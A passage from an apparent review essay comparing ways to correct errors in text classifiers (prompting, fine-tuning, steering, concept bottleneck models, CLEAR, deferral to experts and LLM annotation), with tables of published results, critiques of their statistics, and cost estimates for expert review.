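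For prompting, a person told GPT-4 which of its predictions were wrong. For fine-tuning, a person identified the mispredictions of three small models, which were then trained on those cases. The models were BERT, Meta's OPT and Google's T5, each with 110 to 350 million weights. Li and colleagues had developed the steering method to make models more truthful. There were three kinds of concept bottleneck model: one with human concept labels, one with concept labels from GPT-4, and one with concept embeddings. The last method was CLEAR, which looks for its own likely errors and uses more of its network on them.

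These are the macro F1 scores on CEBaB before and after correction, in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Correction | Model | Test set | Development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GPT-4 | 45.87 → 48.32 | 46.52 → 46.52 |
| Fine-tuning | BERT | 79.75 → 81.23 | 80.03 → 76.43 |
| Fine-tuning | OPT | 81.37 → 82.16 | 82.65 → 80.84 |
| Fine-tuning | T5 | 82.65 → 83.34 | 82.64 → 80.67 |
| Steering | T5 | 82.65 → 83.29 | 82.64 → 82.64 |
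| Concepts, human labels | T5 | 80.63 → 81.05 | 81.05 → 81.05 |
| Concepts, GPT-4's labels | T5 | 77.22 → 76.87 | 78.25 → 78.25 |
| Concept embeddings | T5 | 80.69 → 81.42 | 81.32 → 81.32 |
| CLEAR | T5 | 81.30 → 82.14 | 81.62 → 81.62 |

Fine-tuned T5 had the highest test score, but its development score fell by almost 2 points, which Tan and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting. Steering did nearly as well on the test set without that loss. Correcting concepts raised the concept score of the T5 bottleneck from 87.96 to 90.21, but the ratings improved much less. With GPT-4's concept labels, correction made the ratings slightly worse.

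The results on the other two test sets are similar. For the essays, the figures measure error, so lower is better:

| Correction | Model | Films (macro F1) | Essays (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GPT-4 | 68.74 → 69.84 | 1.534 → 1.685 |
| Fine-tuning | T5 | 79.87 → 81.53 | 0.714 → 0.581 |
| Steering | T5 | 79.87 → 81.25 | 0.714 → 0.634 |
| Concepts, human labels | T5 | 78.26 → 79.95 | 0.857 → 0.826 |
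| Concepts, GPT-4's labels | T5 | 76.30 → 75.68 | 0.891 → 0.936 |
| Concept embeddings | T5 | 79.64 → 80.72 | 0.713 → 0.684 |
| CLEAR | T5 | 80.63 → 80.95 | 0.694 → 0.624 |

GPT-4 graded the essays worse after its errors were pointed out. How much worse is unclear, because the measure is root mean square error in the caption of the paper's table but mean squared error in the column headings. GPT-4's typical error grew from about 1.5 to 1.7 grades if the caption is right, or from about 1.2 to 1.3 if the headings are.

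### What the comparison leaves open

GPT-4 had no training on these datasets, while the small models had trained on all the training examples. The 35-point gap between prompted GPT-4 and fine-tuned T5 on CEBaB existed before any corrections, so it provides almost no evidence about prompting as a way to correct errors.

Part of GPT-4's low starting score may come from the prompt used. In *Confidently Wrong*, GPT-5.4 got 143 of the 154 clauses right with a prompt that had no worked examples. With a standard prompt that included examples, it answered "yes" to nearly every clause and got only 83 right.

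GPT-4's improvement is also smaller than guessing would have produced. If it rated about 46 percent of the CEBaB reviews correctly and a person told it which ratings were wrong, replacing each wrong rating with a random choice from the other four would have added 13 or 14 points. GPT-4 gained only 2.45 points. The film reviews have only two labels, so switching every answer marked wrong would have raised the score to 100 percent, but it rose by only 1.1 points. Either GPT-4 mostly kept its original answers or the prompts didn't indicate which ones were wrong.

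How to interpret the fine-tuning results depends on where the flagged cases came from, which the paper does not make clear. If they came from the test set, the models trained on some of the cases later used to measure their improvement, and the development set gives the fairer result. That would explain why fine-tuning improved the test score and worsened the development score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, when scores on two sets of unseen texts from the same source should normally move together. But T5's test score rose by only 0.69 points, which counts against this explanation, because training on the right answers to all its test errors should have raised the score much more.

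The new version of T5 classifies roughly 12 more reviews correctly on the test set and 33 fewer on the development set. Someone deciding whether to install it would probably keep the old version.

For most of the other methods, the development column doesn't really test side effects. The scores for prompting, steering and the concept bottlenecks on CEBaB are identical before and after correction, to two decimal places. That makes sense for concept correction, which affects only the reviews an expert edits. But Tan and colleagues describe the steering method as acting on every example, so it should have changed at least a few development answers. They probably didn't apply it to that set. If so, the table can't show whether steering is safer than fine-tuning.

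The film results for concepts labelled by GPT-4 are puzzling in a similar way. With two labels, changing only wrong predictions can't lower the score, but T5's score fell from 76.30 to 75.68. Either the corrections also changed some right predictions, or the before and after scores came from different training runs.

The film results are too imprecise to rank the methods. With 50 test reviews, each review accounts for 2 percentage points of accuracy, so every gain in the film column represents less than one additional correct review per run. At 80 percent accuracy, the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

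CEBaB is large enough to detect smaller differences, but the gains on it are also small. The paper's main table gives CLEAR a final score of 82.14, and a later table gives 81.80, apparently for the same system. This 0.34-point gap is nearly as large as the 0.42 points the T5 bottleneck gained from concept correction. Because the paper reports averages instead of counts of corrected and broken answers, readers can't run McNemar's test on any of its results.

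The tables also have no row for a label override, in which a person replaces the model's wrong rating with the right one. T5 gets about 290 ratings wrong on CEBaB. If a person who can identify these errors had corrected a dozen of them by hand, the score would have risen about as much as it did with fine-tuning.

T5 scored 82.65 on CEBaB without correction, while the T5 concept bottleneck scored 81.05 after correction, so adding the concept layer lowered accuracy by more than the corrections raised it. The essays are a partial exception, because corrected concept embeddings had a slightly lower error than uncorrected T5 (0.684 against 0.714). On the film reviews, the corrected bottleneck and uncorrected T5 scored almost the same.

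A fairer comparison would start from a single open language model, since a developer can prompt it, fine-tune it, steer it and train a concept layer on its hidden states. Each method would get the same flagged cases from a design set, and each corrected version would run on the same untouched test set. A label override would change no predictions on the test set, so the benefit of any other method over an override would be the number of errors it corrects there minus the number it introduces.

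### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same task

Several studies have compared prompting with fine-tuning more carefully, though they usually train a new classifier rather than correct one that already works. Unlike the CLEAR paper, *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) compares the two methods using the same labelled examples. It tests three sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with film reviews given either in the prompt or as training data. Fine-tuning was more accurate at every size, sometimes by more than 30 points. But GPT-2 is very bad at learning from a prompt, so the gap should be much smaller for a current model.

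*Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Kermani and colleagues in which fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B raised its F1 score for detecting anxiety in Reddit posts from 0.74 to 0.86. Huynh and Pham then tested newer models on the same collection of posts. Claude Sonnet 5, with a prompt and no training, scored 0.846. An encoder with 110 million weights, fine-tuned on about 30,000 posts, scored 0.831. In this case, switching from prompted LLaMA to prompted Claude raised the score nearly as much as fine-tuning LLaMA did.

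Huynh and Pham also tested how much the models relied on the names of conditions. Each post is labeled with the forum it came from, and 69 percent of the posts from the anxiety forum contain the word "anxiety" or a variant. When the researchers deleted the names of conditions from the test posts, the scores fell by between 8.6 and 25.4 points. A language model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA, depended most on these words, even more than a simple word-frequency classifier did. A prompted commercial model depended on them least. The researchers didn't run this test on Claude.

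Deleting words can test a correction as well as the suspected cause of a single error. If the restaurant site has fine-tuned its classifier on reviews that mention music, removing a passing mention of music from a held-out review should not change the classifier's rating.

The results of such comparisons also depend on the labels. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the best encoder at judging whether film reviews were positive, with a macro F1 of 96.5 against 94.8. On AG News, where the labels are four broad topics, the encoder won by 94.6 to 91.4. Worked examples raised GPT-4o's score from 87.0 to 90.5 on short film-review phrases but slightly lowered Claude's on AG News. The encoders had trained on between 25,000 and 560,000 labelled texts, far more than an expert will flag.

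*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for this pattern. Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the models built in 24 research papers with Jev, one of a new kind of model that takes a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option. The questions used the papers' own label definitions.

Without any training examples, Jev matched or beat the published result on 12 of 46 test sets. These included all eight where the published method had not trained on the paper's labels, but only four of the 38 where it had. Jev did well when a label's name was enough to apply it, and badly when annotators had followed conventions that the name doesn't reveal. In one dataset of hateful posts, the annotators also used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts,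 whereas the annotators had applied it to 150.

Unstated conventions were the main cause on 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short, according to a classification that a language model drafted and one of the researchers checked. Similar models from three other companies also fell short on every one of these sets on which the researchers tested them.

The most useful part of the study for someone correcting a classifier is what happened when the models could learn from 500 labelled examples, plus a validation set. This is fewer than the 900 reviews in the restaurant site's design set. The researchers measured how much of the gap between untrained Jev and the published method each approach closed, on 13 tasks:

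| Approach | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoders | 59% |
| Jev with rewritten questions | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 97% |

Fine-tuning was therefore the best of the three methods for a large language model and the worst for a small encoder. The large model learned the conventions almost completely from 500 examples, but the encoder did not. Closing 97 percent of the gap is a strong result because the published methods often used many more training examples.

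The method in the middle row is only partly prompting. A program rewrites the questions, Jev answers them, and a small linear classifier turns the answers into a label. If one of the questions were whether the reviewer praises the noise level, this would be very close to a concept bottleneck. Unmodified GEPA, the tool that revises prompts after errors, closed only about half as much of the gap. The main difference was that the middle row's search judged each question by how much it helped the linear classifier.

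Šuppa and Kopčan also tested whether writing the conventions down would be enough. From the rewritten questions, they took 65 sentences that each state a convention and added them to the original questions. This raised scores by 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 points for the full set of rewritten questions. An expert's rule about music and noise would be this kind of sentence and should help, but examples seem to contain much information about a label that nobody has managed to state as a rule.

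A prompt that falls short overall may still be good enough for some cases. Jev reports a confidence with each answer. On three of the test sets where its accuracy had been below the published figure, it usually matched that figure by answering only when its confidence was high. It then answered between 41 and 87 percent of the cases and left the rest for someone else.

Fine-tuning still works better on specialised data. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), small fine-tuned models classified political conflict events better than prompted models 100 to 6,000 times their size, although the paper tested only cheaper commercial models, such as Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku. *VRLLM* (2026) tested much stronger models on a company's transaction records, converted into text. GPT-6 Astra, prompted without training, did far better than earlier models. However, every prompted model scored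 zero on the measure that mattered for production, the share of target transactions caught at a set rate of false alarms.

The researchers had asked those models for a score from 1 to 1,000, and a measure like this depends on the exact order of the highest-scoring cases. A prompted model can separate most cases well and still order the top ones badly. Good average accuracy would not be enough for a clinic that wants to catch as many urgent messages as possible while sending its doctors only a few false alarms a day.

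### Concept bottlenecks and ordinary classifiers

The CLEAR paper suggests that a concept layer costs about 2 points of macro F1 on restaurant reviews. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REC-CBM*, made a similar comparison on three sets of students' work: short answers, essays, and answers to reading comprehension questions. They built ordinary classifiers and concept bottlenecks on the same encoders and averaged each result over five runs. Their own model, REC-CBM, reads the text separately for each concept and adjusts the concept scores to allow for labelling errors. These are macro F1 scores for the grades, in percent:

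| Model | Short answers | Essays | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 37.6 | 22.5 | 35.4 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 56.3 | 52.6 | 51.4 |
| RoBERTa, plain bottleneck | 55.8 | 52.6 | 51.3 |
| RoBERTa, REC-CBM | 57.0 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 56.4 | 50.8 | 47.8 |
| T5, plain bottleneck | 48.4 | 47.3 | 48.1 |
| T5, REC-CBM | 54.7 | 48.6 | 50.0 |

With RoBERTa, the plain bottleneck scored almost as well as an ordinary classifier. With T5, it scored 8 points lower on the short answers but no lower on the reading questions. The loss from adding a concept layer depends on the encoder and the task, so a developer should train an ordinary classifier alongside it to measure the difference. The short-answer test set has only about 230 answers, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance. Grading from a list of criteria should suit concept bottlenecks, as the X-ray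 task does. Mistral-7B is an old and small model, so its scores are a poor guide to what current prompted models can do.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced predicted concepts with other values and recomputed the grades. True values left accuracy the same or raised it slightly. Replacing the largest number of concepts with deliberately wrong values lowered it by 30 to 45 points. They reasonably take this as evidence that the grades depend on the concepts. The results also mean that an expert's correct edits would improve this model's accuracy only slightly, if at all, while careless edits could lower it substantially.

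Zhao and colleagues probably underestimated the gain because they replaced the concepts that the model was most confident about. Those were mostly right already, so supplying the true value changed little. An expert would start from a grade that looks wrong and search for the concept behind it. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the label layer had learned from predicted concept scores, which are less extreme than the true values an expert enters. Koh and colleagues' X-ray models had the same problem.

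## What the expert's work costs and how reliable it is

Most of the experiments so far used correct values from a dataset instead of asking an expert. A program can look those values up without human effort, and they are correct by definition, whereas a real expert needs time for every case and sometimes makes mistakes.

### One-off and recurring work

Some of an expert's work happens once, while the rest comes back with every new batch of texts. These figures assume that an expert takes a minute to read and rate a review, and 15 seconds to label one concept in it:

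| Task | Amount | Expert's time |
|---|---|---|
| Find 100 errors by random reading, at a 5% error rate | 2,000 reviews | 33 hours, once |
| Label four concepts in CEBaB's 1,755 training reviews | 7,020 labels | 29 hours, once |
| Check every new review, at 10,000 a month | 10,000 reviews | 167 hours every month |
| Check only the least confident tenth | 1,000 reviews | 17 hours every month |

Writing a rule or fine-tuning on flagged cases requires the work in the first row. A concept bottleneck also requires the work in the second. Label overrides and concept interventions fix one case at a time, so they require the work in the third or fourth row for as long as the classifier is in use. Checking every case takes 2,000 hours a year, which is a full-time job. Checking only the tenth of cases where the classifier is least confident takes 200 hours a year and, with the error rates assumed earlier,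 finds 200 of the 500 errors each month.

One-off work saves expert time only if the correction prevents enough errors. Suppose the 33 hours in the first row lead to a rule that prevents a net 100 errors a month. An expert would have to read about 500 low-confidence reviews to catch that many by hand, which takes about 8 hours, so the rule makes up for the 33 hours after four months. If it prevents only 20 errors a month, that takes 20 months, and the site may well have replaced the model by then. The correct labels would still be useful for testing the new model, but the list of errors would not, because a new model makes different ones.

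These hours are a low estimate. Having two experts rate each review independently doubles them, before any time spent settling disagreements. Rushing the work is risky because mistakes in training labels carry over into the model. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that even moderate errors in concept labels worsened predictions and made later interventions less effective.

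Simulated experts can make the recurring work look smaller than it is. *NeRD* (2026) describes a model that diagnoses skin lesions from photos and writes out its reasoning concept by concept. When the researchers replaced its wrong concepts with the true ones, accuracy rose from 80.76 to 85.82 percent. The average was 2.26 corrections per case, which would take about half a minute at 15 seconds each. But they corrected only the 73 cases in which both the diagnosis and at least one concept were wrong. A doctor who knew which diagnoses were wrong could probably correct them directly. The percentages fit a test set of 395 images, which would mean that only 20 of the 73 diagnoses became right, even with every concept correct.

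### What people do when they can change the concepts

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested concept interventions with real people. In their first study, 363 members of the public in the UK each classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent. They were not security experts. A concept bottleneck model had classified the same emails, and each participant saw eight that it got right and two that it got wrong. The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

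- one group had no help
- one saw the model's label
- one saw the label and whether the model had detected each of six concepts
- one saw the same information and could also switch any concept on or off, which updated the label

Three of the concepts were signs of fraud: a warning about a problem, time pressure and a request to open an attachment. The other three were signs of a legitimate email: news about an existing service, a businesslike tone and a request for a reply.

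Accuracy was 76 percent without help, 81 percent with the label, and 83 percent in both groups that saw the concepts. All three kinds of help were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

The concepts seemed to matter more when the model was wrong. On those emails, people who saw the label and fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the label. This is the study's best result for showing concepts, but it barely reached significance (p = 0.047) and comes from only six misclassified emails. The group with fixed concepts did no better on these emails than the group with no help. The most likely explanation is that the wrong label misled people and the concepts partly offset this. The group that could change the concepts was not significantly better than the label-only group here.

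People changed 22 percent of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 9 percent of those it had got right. Of the 87 people who could change concepts, 31 (36 percent) never did. Changing concepts didn't improve accuracy, which was 82 percent on emails where people changed at least one concept and 83 percent on the others.

The second study went better. Here, 342 members of the public decided which of two kinds of sparrow a photo showed, using six visible features such as a striped chest or a white throat:

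| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no help | 76% | 73% |
| With the label | 81% | 79% |
| With the label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| With the label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy where people changed a concept | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy where they changed none | 83% | 79% |

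About a third of the people who could change the bird concepts never did. The rest were 86 percent accurate, significantly better than the label-only group's 79 percent. Motivation may explain some of that difference, since people who bother to change concepts may also look more carefully at the photos. Bogani and colleagues argue that it can't explain all of it, because leaving out the inactive participants made no comparable difference in the email study.

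The comparison with unaided people is weaker in the bird experiment. The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and about two thirds of those failures were in the unaided group.

### Why the birds were easier to correct

Bogani and colleagues conclude that changeable concepts help when people are unsure of the answer and the concepts are easy to see. Most people have an opinion about whether an email is a scam, but few can tell a Le Conte's sparrow from a Savannah sparrow. A striped chest is less open to interpretation than a businesslike tone. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts, they agreed on 90 percent of the bird concepts and 74 percent of the email concepts.

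The rates at which people changed concepts suggest another reason. People changed 22 percent of the wrong concepts, which corrected them, and 9 percent of the right ones, which introduced errors. At those rates, they introduce more errors than they correct unless at least 29 percent of the concepts were wrong to begin with. For the birds, the break-even point is 13 percent.

Each participant saw 60 concept values, six for each of ten items, and made an average of 6.9 changes to emails and 9.6 to birds. If each change was to a different concept, about 19 percent of the email concepts and 39 percent of the bird concepts must have been wrong. The average participant then did this:

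| | Wrong concepts repaired | Right concepts spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Birds | 7.7 | 1.8 |

The email figures may overstate people's errors. Language models produced that dataset's concept labels, working from experts' labels for some of the emails, so some of the concepts counted as right before people changed them may have been wrong.

More accurate concept predictions would also have helped the email model little. On its full test set, it was 92.3 percent accurate with its own concept predictions and about 93 percent accurate with the dataset's concept labels. For the bird model, the dataset's labels raised accuracy from 81.4 to 100 percent. Before asking an expert to correct anything, a developer can make this comparison by running the label layer on the human concept labels for the development set. If accuracy barely rises, correcting concepts will mostly waste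 the expert's time.

The restaurant site's noise concept probably falls between these two cases. CEBaB's crowdworkers usually reached a majority on it, but whether praise for the music counts as praise for the noise level depends on how the concept is defined. A written rule would settle that question and make the concept more like the striped chest.

### The same test with doctors

Experts should be better at spotting wrong concepts, but there is little evidence that this improves their decisions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors with dermatology expertise to diagnose ten photos each. Every photo showed either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can look similar. A concept bottleneck model provided a second opinion based on 22 concepts, each of which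 the doctors could adjust with a slider. The model was right on 70 percent of these photos.

Seven of the doctors changed concepts, 93 times in all, and five never did. The seven were right on 55 of 70 diagnoses (78.6 percent) and the five on 39 of 50 (78.0 percent). A study this small could miss a real benefit from changing concepts. It also had no group working without the model, so it can't show whether the model helped the doctors.

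The doctors' changes mostly made the concept values more accurate but did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis, which suggests that the model gave little weight to the features that the doctors considered worth correcting. Furby and colleagues classified 45 of the 93 changes as either attempts to see how the model would react or cases where the doctor was unsure.

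On photos where doctors changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent on the other photos. Since the model was 70 percent accurate, Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts helps doctors trust the model to the right degree. It is equally possible that doctors changed concepts when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

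The same team had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from a model. Changing concepts did not significantly improve their play either.

### Letting the model decide when to ask

If experts can't check every case, the model can choose which ones to send them, an approach called learning to defer. *DeCoDe* (2025) points out that many such methods treat the person as the safe choice, although people's accuracy varies with their expertise and how well they know the task.

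Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, allow for the person's mistakes. Their model has one extra option for every concept and for the final label, which is to ask a person. A wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and each question costs an additional $\lambda$. The model should therefore ask when

$$P(\text{model wrong}) > \lambda + P(\text{person wrong})$$

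Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the expert mislabels noise 5 percent of the time. Asking the expert about noise is then worthwhile only if the model's chance of mislabeling it is above 15 percent. If the expert is wrong 20 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 30 percent.

The model was 90 percent sure that the Phoenix review expressed a positive opinion about the noise, so it would not ask the expert if it relied on that confidence alone. A model that learns to defer can learn to ask about such reviews even when it is confident, if its training data contain enough reviews in which it misread a remark about music and the expert didn't.

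To learn this, the model needs the person's own answers on the training texts as well as the correct answers. If a new expert has to label all four concepts in CEBaB's training reviews, the labelling takes another 29 hours, but it only has to be done once.

In one test, the model classified small photos of animals and vehicles using 16 concepts, which could not distinguish some classes, such as deer and cats. With $\lambda$, the penalty for consulting a person, at zero, people labeled about 18 percent of the photos, and accuracy reached 98.4 percent. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the penalty outweighed the benefit of consulting people, and accuracy fell to 82.9 percent. The labels came from real people, but the researchers simulated the answers about concepts and made them always correct.

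When the simulated people made mistakes about concepts, asking about concepts no longer helped. On photos of birds, a model that could get answers about both concepts and species did no better than one that could get answers only about species. The simulated person always gave the correct species in this experiment, so asking for it was the better choice anyway.

Checking only some of the concepts can still save time. For a photo of a sparrow, the model selected 5 of its 112 concepts for checking, including some about parts of the bird that were hard to see. Some of the answers were wrong, but the model's prediction changed from the wrong species to the right one. At 15 seconds per concept, checking five would take 75 seconds, and checking all 112 would take 28 minutes.

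Pugnana and colleagues use the same penalty $\lambda$ for a question about a concept as for one about the label. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because concepts should be easier to judge. On the restaurant site, a developer could base each $\lambda$ on the measured time per answer (15 seconds for a concept and a minute for a rating).

### How CLEAR does without the expert

CLEAR, the self-correction method that gave the right rating for the Phoenix review, finds its likely errors without asking anyone. Its network contains many small subnetworks and normally uses only a few for each text. For each concept, a component called a router scores the subnetworks and picks those with the highest scores. The correction then works like this:

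1. The program computes the entropy of the router's scores and of the concept scores, which is high when the model is unsure.
2. A clustering method, k-means, divides the predictions into a more confident and a less confident group, so nobody has to choose a threshold by hand.
3. If both the routing and the concept scores look suspect, the program flags the concept prediction as a possible error.
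4. For flagged predictions, the router uses more subnetworks, and the model recomputes the concept and the label.

The weights don't change during the correction. During training, the developers gradually increase the number of subnetworks, usually starting about halfway through, so that the model learns to use more of them. Without this gradual increase, extra subnetworks helped very little.

Tan and colleagues describe step 3 inconsistently. They first identify the less confident group as the difficult cases, but then say to flag a prediction when both confidence levels "surpass" their thresholds. Taken literally, the second rule would flag the predictions the model is most sure of. They probably meant that the entropy has to exceed the threshold, but anyone reproducing the method should check their code.

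They compared CLEAR's flags with perfect flags, which used human labels to identify every wrong prediction. They also tried using all the subnetworks for every text. The first two columns are macro F1 scores in percent, and the last is an error, so lower is better:

| Where the model uses extra subnetworks | Restaurants (CEBaB) | Films (IMDB-C) | Essays (ASAP-C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 81.30 | 80.63 | 0.694 |
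| Everywhere | 78.81 | 78.55 | 0.726 |
| Where CLEAR suspects an error | 81.80 | 80.95 | 0.624 |
| Where human labels show an error | 82.06 | 81.36 | 0.597 |

CLEAR gained 0.50 points on the restaurant reviews, compared to 0.76 with perfect flags. On the film reviews it gained 0.32, compared to 0.73, but with only 50 test reviews neither gain is strong evidence. On the essays, it gained about 70 percent as much as it did with perfect flags. Automatic flagging therefore seems to replace much of the expert's work in finding errors.

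But the gain is small even with perfect flags. If macro F1 roughly equals accuracy, the model misclassifies about 19 percent of the restaurant reviews, and extra subnetworks corrected about one in 25 of those errors. Overriding the labels would have corrected them all.

In the second row, using extra subnetworks on every input lost 2.49 points, and Tan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to overfitting. With perfect flags, the correction can only repair errors, and it added 0.76 points. If both versions used the same number of subnetworks, using them on every input must have repaired the same errors but broken right answers worth about 3.25 points. That gives a correction rate and a disruption rate of about 4 percent each. The extra computing seems to change right and wrong answers about equally often, so the gain depends on flags that apply it mainly to wrong ones.

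CLEAR also needs human work before it can run on its own, because its training data include concept labels, which crowdworkers supplied for CEBaB. The method avoids the recurring checks in the last two rows of the first table, but not the 29 hours in the second.

### Language models as annotators

A language model could do that labelling for less than $2. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) lists prices for eight models, of which Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most expensive at $1 per million input tokens. The estimate assumes that labelling all 7,020 CEBaB concepts takes 200 tokens per question. The waste in the paper's title comes from classifying one text at a time, but avoiding it would save little compared with 29 hours of an expert's work. The choice between the model and the expert therefore depends mainly on whether the model's labels are good enough.

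*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one study, GPT-4 labelled political tweets more accurately than both experts and crowdworkers. In another, from 2026, models were far from reliably accurate, even on features where human coders agreed strongly.

Specialised tasks are harder for language models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the written guidelines that experts had followed in finance, law and biomedicine. They then compared the models' answers with the experts' labels on 200 cases from each of five datasets. With a plain prompt, four models averaged between 64 and 69 percent accuracy. The field was a poor predictor of accuracy, since the models scored 83.5 to 86.5 percent on one legal dataset and only 43 to 47 percent on another.

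Asking the models to reason step by step lowered all four averages slightly. Having three models discuss their answers helped, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its answer, even when the others were right. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do much better. Tseng and colleagues didn't have new experts label the same cases, so it's unclear how closely a second expert would have matched the labels.

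A more recent paper, *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026), did compare models with several people. Four people used metadata to decide which of 1,047 items to keep. Their agreement was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. It fell by about 0.30 when GPT-5.2 replaced one of the people, and by about 0.33 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The GPT-5.2 run cost about $2.52, while a person spending a minute per item would need more than 17 hours.

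The experts in that study weren't a reliable standard either, since the two agreed with each other less than one of them agreed with a non-expert. If the experts disagree this much, a model can't match both, and part of its apparent error comes from an unclear task.

Experts are more likely to disagree about a text when language models disagree about it. Disagreement among models can be a sign that the text has no clear right answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, experts agreed on 93 percent of the texts where models mostly agreed, but on only 60 percent of those where models were divided. Two people answering a yes-or-no question by coin toss would agree 50 percent of the time.

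If each text has a right answer and two experts make independent mistakes at the same rate $e$, they agree on a share $1 - 2e(1-e)$ of the texts. Agreement of 93 percent then means that each expert is wrong about 4 percent of the time, and agreement of 60 percent means about 28 percent. If a classifier is wrong on 20 percent of the texts with 60 percent agreement, having a single expert relabel them all would raise the error rate to 28 percent. One expert's opinion is therefore not enough to override the classifier's labels on these texts.

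The restaurant site could therefore have several models label the noise concept first. Where the models agree, an expert would check only a random sample of the labels. Checking 200 labels takes 50 minutes and gives a margin of error of about 5 points if about 85 percent are right. The expert would spend most of their time on reviews where the models disagree, and a second expert would label the same reviews independently. If the two experts also keep disagreeing about music, they should rewrite the definition of the noise concept before labelling any more.
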